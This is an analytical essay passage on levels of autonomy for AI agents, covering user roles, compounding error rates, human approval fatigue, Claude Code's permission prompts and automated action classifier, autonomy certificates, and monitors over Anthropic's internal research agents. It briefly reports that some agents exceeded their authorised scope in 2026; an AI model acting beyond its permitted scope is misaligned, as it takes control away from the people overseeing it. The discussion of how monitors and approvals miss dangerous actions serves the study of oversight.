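*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the role the user plays. It illustrates all five roles with the same request, in which the user asks an agent to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, its tools and the computer it works on are the same in each case.

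| User's role | How the work proceeds | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans the research and does it. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code | The agent acts only when she calls on it or approves |
| Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. She analyses the data while the agent reads reports, and both write in a shared document | She can take over any part at any time |
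| Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work. It asks her which literature to explore further and whether its references are reliable | Good ways to give feedback; she can pause the agent and request changes |
| Approver | The agent chooses the sources and data itself. It turns to her for passwords and for consent to steps she has marked as needing approval | Approval of consequential actions, under conditions she can set |
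| Observer | The agent produces the whole report. She can read a log of what it does | An emergency off switch |

The agent may ask either the consultant or the approver about the format of the report. It asks the consultant what she wants, but tells the approver that it has chosen a short document with bullet points and asks her to confirm. This puts the approver in a similar position to the caseworker with the drafted refusal, who only looks for a reason to object.

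The term "approver" can be misleading. A caseworker under recommendation approval has to agree to every decision, but Feng and colleagues' approver agrees only to consequential actions, and the agent carries out the rest by itself. Most of the agent's steps are therefore under supervised automation. The observer has less control than the supervisors in the benefits office, who can change a threshold or reverse a refusal without shutting everything down.

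Users also need to know which role they have. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure of their role, and some were wrong about when they had to take over.

The older ten-level scale can describe an agent's individual actions but not the agent as a whole. When the user is an approver, consequential actions are at level 5 because they wait for consent. Other actions are at level 7, 8 or 9, depending on what the user learns afterwards. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) matches the ten levels to its own five agent levels. An agent that only carries out assigned tasks corresponds to levels 5 and 6, and one that can also split up a task and start new parts of it corresponds to levels 6 and 7.

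The two ranges overlap at level 6 because the older scale doesn't record who divides up the work. Hasan and colleagues therefore list four powers separately: carrying out a task, splitting it up, starting new tasks, and changing who works with whom. Their match is less convincing at the top. They equate an agent under human oversight with levels 8 to 10, but at level 10 the computer ignores people.

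The user's role is only one part of an agent's risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates the operator and collaborator levels as low risk, the consultant and approver levels as medium, and the observer level as high. But it also scores an agent on twelve dimensions, including whether anyone can undo its actions, and a single high score puts the agent in the top risk tier. This precaution is sensible because an agent that can make irreversible payments is dangerous even if a person approves each one, since she may not read what she approves.

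### How errors add up

Suppose each of an agent's steps has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the errors are independent and nobody checks anything. The chance that all *n* steps are right is 0.995ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is:

1 − 0.995ⁿ

| Steps in the task | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 500 | 92% |

An agent that gets 99.5% of steps right makes at least one mistake in most 200-step tasks. To reduce the chance of any mistake in such a task to 5%, it could get only about one step in 3,900 wrong, instead of one in 200.

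The calculation is too pessimistic where an agent notices that a command has failed and corrects it. It is also doubtful that errors are independent, because an agent that has misread the rule on arrears will probably apply it wrongly to every claim. If errors cluster like this, then for the same average error rate, more tasks will be free of errors, but the tasks that go wrong will contain many.

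The timing of checks also matters, because later steps may build on an error. If the manager checks only at the end of a 200-step task, the agent takes about 100 more steps, on average, after an error before she can see it. If she checks every 20 steps, it takes about ten.

Approving every action prevents errors only if the approver recognises them. If she catches 90% of the wrong steps, the chance of an error in the 200-step task falls from 63% to about 10%. If she catches 14%, it only falls to 58%. (In an experiment described below, people caught about this share of dangerous commands.)

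### One person and ten agents

If the manager supervises ten agents that each take 200 steps and has to approve every action, she gets 2,000 prompts. At 30 seconds each, they would take almost 17 hours. To finish in an eight-hour day, she would have to answer one every 14 seconds, even less than the 43 seconds that made approval nominal in the benefits office.

If the agents ask only about their ten risky actions each, she gets 100 prompts, which take 50 minutes. This is manageable but harder than it sounds, because each prompt may concern a different task from the one before, and she first has to remember what that agent is doing and why. The agents also have to wait for one another. If all ten ask at once, the last one waits four and a half minutes before she gets to it.

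People who approve only finished results are interrupted less but still have a lot to read. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes how programmers who delegate whole tasks rely more on evidence from the agent, such as automated tests that its code has passed. This saves time, but the tests, like planted errors, cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of.

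### What users do with permission prompts

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every command and file change. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

Like a low override rate, the 97% figure proves little on its own, since most commands are harmless. Users may read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject a safe one because she prefers another approach. Still, the difference between commands and plans is a reason to ask people about plans, since they evidently have something to contribute there.

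Better evidence about attention comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment. Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A person who approved every action of ten agents would reach her fiftieth prompt after each agent had taken only five steps.

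The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. They also didn't know which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. Developers might do better with their own code, but research on long, uneventful monitoring would predict the decline over a session.

Anthropic compared the testers with a separate classifier that reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have stopped 943, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone. If the testers had caught those 116 at the same rate as dangerous commands in general, they would have stopped about 16.

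These results measure how many bad actions each kind of review stops (the *c* of the earlier formula) but not how many good actions it blocks (the *f*), which also determines whether a check is worth having. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the agent and wants customers to use it for longer tasks.

Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October it announced that most Claude apps would follow a week later. Osmani explains that OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar function, in which a separate reviewer agent gives the final approval. In both products, an action can go ahead without a person's approval, so these actions are under supervised automation. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

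Many users no longer approve each action. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and by June 2026 about half of the active users of its command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance.

### Do experienced users interrupt more?

Experienced users give the agent more freedom, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced ones in about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the moment the agent stops.)

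Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and stresses that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the figures, because the interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, but more than 90% of turns still run without an interruption.

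The comparison also somewhat favours experienced users. A beginner who is asked to approve each action can reject a bad one, so she has less need to interrupt. A fairer measure would count rejections as well as interruptions, though it still would not show whether people stepped in at the right moments. In about a third of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

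The agent can also stop by itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This resembles Feng and colleagues' consultant role. It protects the user only if the agent is unsure when it ought to be, because an agent that confidently misreads the rule on arrears is unlikely to ask.

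### Is autonomy a design choice?

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, meaning how well it performs. A very capable agent might have to consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only use a calculator might run all day without supervision.

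Their research example shows that this is possible, since the same agent appears at all five levels. There is some evidence from practice too. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The growth was steady across model releases, which suggests that users' habits and product design mattered as well as capability. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

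A low level of autonomy burdens the user more as agents take on longer tasks. Approving 200 actions at 30 seconds each takes 100 minutes. If the user could do the task herself in two hours, the agent saves her at most 20 minutes. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives a similar reason for moving away from constant approvals: nobody can start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps asking for permission.

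Agents can already handle tasks that take many steps. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Claude Mythos Preview can complete tasks that would take a skilled person 16 hours or more.

Human involvement falls as tasks become more complex. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, people had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Commercial pressure also favors less involvement. Anthropic reports that business customers who use automatic checking complete about 25% more code changes. Part of this difference may be because the most active programmers adopt it first, but a company whose agent asks about everything still risks losing customers to competitors whose agents ask less.

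Feng and colleagues are therefore right about what developers can build, but their claim is less useful for predicting what developers will build, because developers give up more by keeping people involved as agents become more capable.

One proposal is for an independent body to issue autonomy certificates, which would confirm the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates with a given model, set of tools and environment. A new tool could invalidate the certificate, much as a substantial change to an autonomous weapon requires a new review in the United States. Certificates would withstand commercial pressure only if customers or the law demanded them. Some agents exceeded their authorised scope in 2026, so a certificate would also need to be backed by technical limits on what the agent can do.

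A proposed test for awarding autonomy certificates can confuse autonomy with capability. The evaluator first lets the agent work alone, then adds human help until it reaches a required success rate. The more help the agent needs, the lower its level. An agent that always waits for consent would correctly get a low level, because it could not finish alone. But an incompetent agent that never asks for anything would also fail alone and get a low level, although it runs without any supervision. To separate autonomy from capability, an evaluator would have to record how often the agent acts without asking, whether or not it succeeds.

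### What it means that Claude "leads" 26% of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research and development AI itself performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The headline figure was that Claude "leads" 26% of this work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5:

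- At **AL3**, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At **AL4**, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- At **AL5**, AI finds a problem, works out what to do about it, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement.

(Hasan and colleagues also use the letters AL, but their levels are different.)

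AL4 is closest to Feng and colleagues' approver, although the definition doesn't specify which actions need consent. AL5 goes further than their observer, because an observer still makes the request. Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and over 90% at AL3 or above. It found no area of work at AL5.

Claude itself made the ratings. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from internal work records and messages of July 2026 and grouped them into 542 broader and narrower categories. Claude then studied how people and AI had done these tasks, and separate Claude models assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky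 and that there is no standard method.

The result depends heavily on where the graders draw the line between "close direction" and "supervision". Suppose exactly 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, and the graders rated a tenth of the true AL3 work one level too high. The real share at AL4 would then be about 19% instead of 26%. The increase since February would still be large if the graders applied the same standard to both months. Human experts could check the ratings by rating a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's answers.

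OpenAI reported in the same month that people still set its research priorities and often intervene in longer tasks. This is compatible with Anthropic's figures, because an agent can do most of the work even when people choose the goals and sometimes step in. But the two reports don't show which company has automated more, because Anthropic's gives the share of work at a certain level, while OpenAI's describes what people still do.

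Raj reports in Anthropic's *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examined the agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, went to people. As with the benefits office's filter, people would also have to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts to find out what the automated systems miss.
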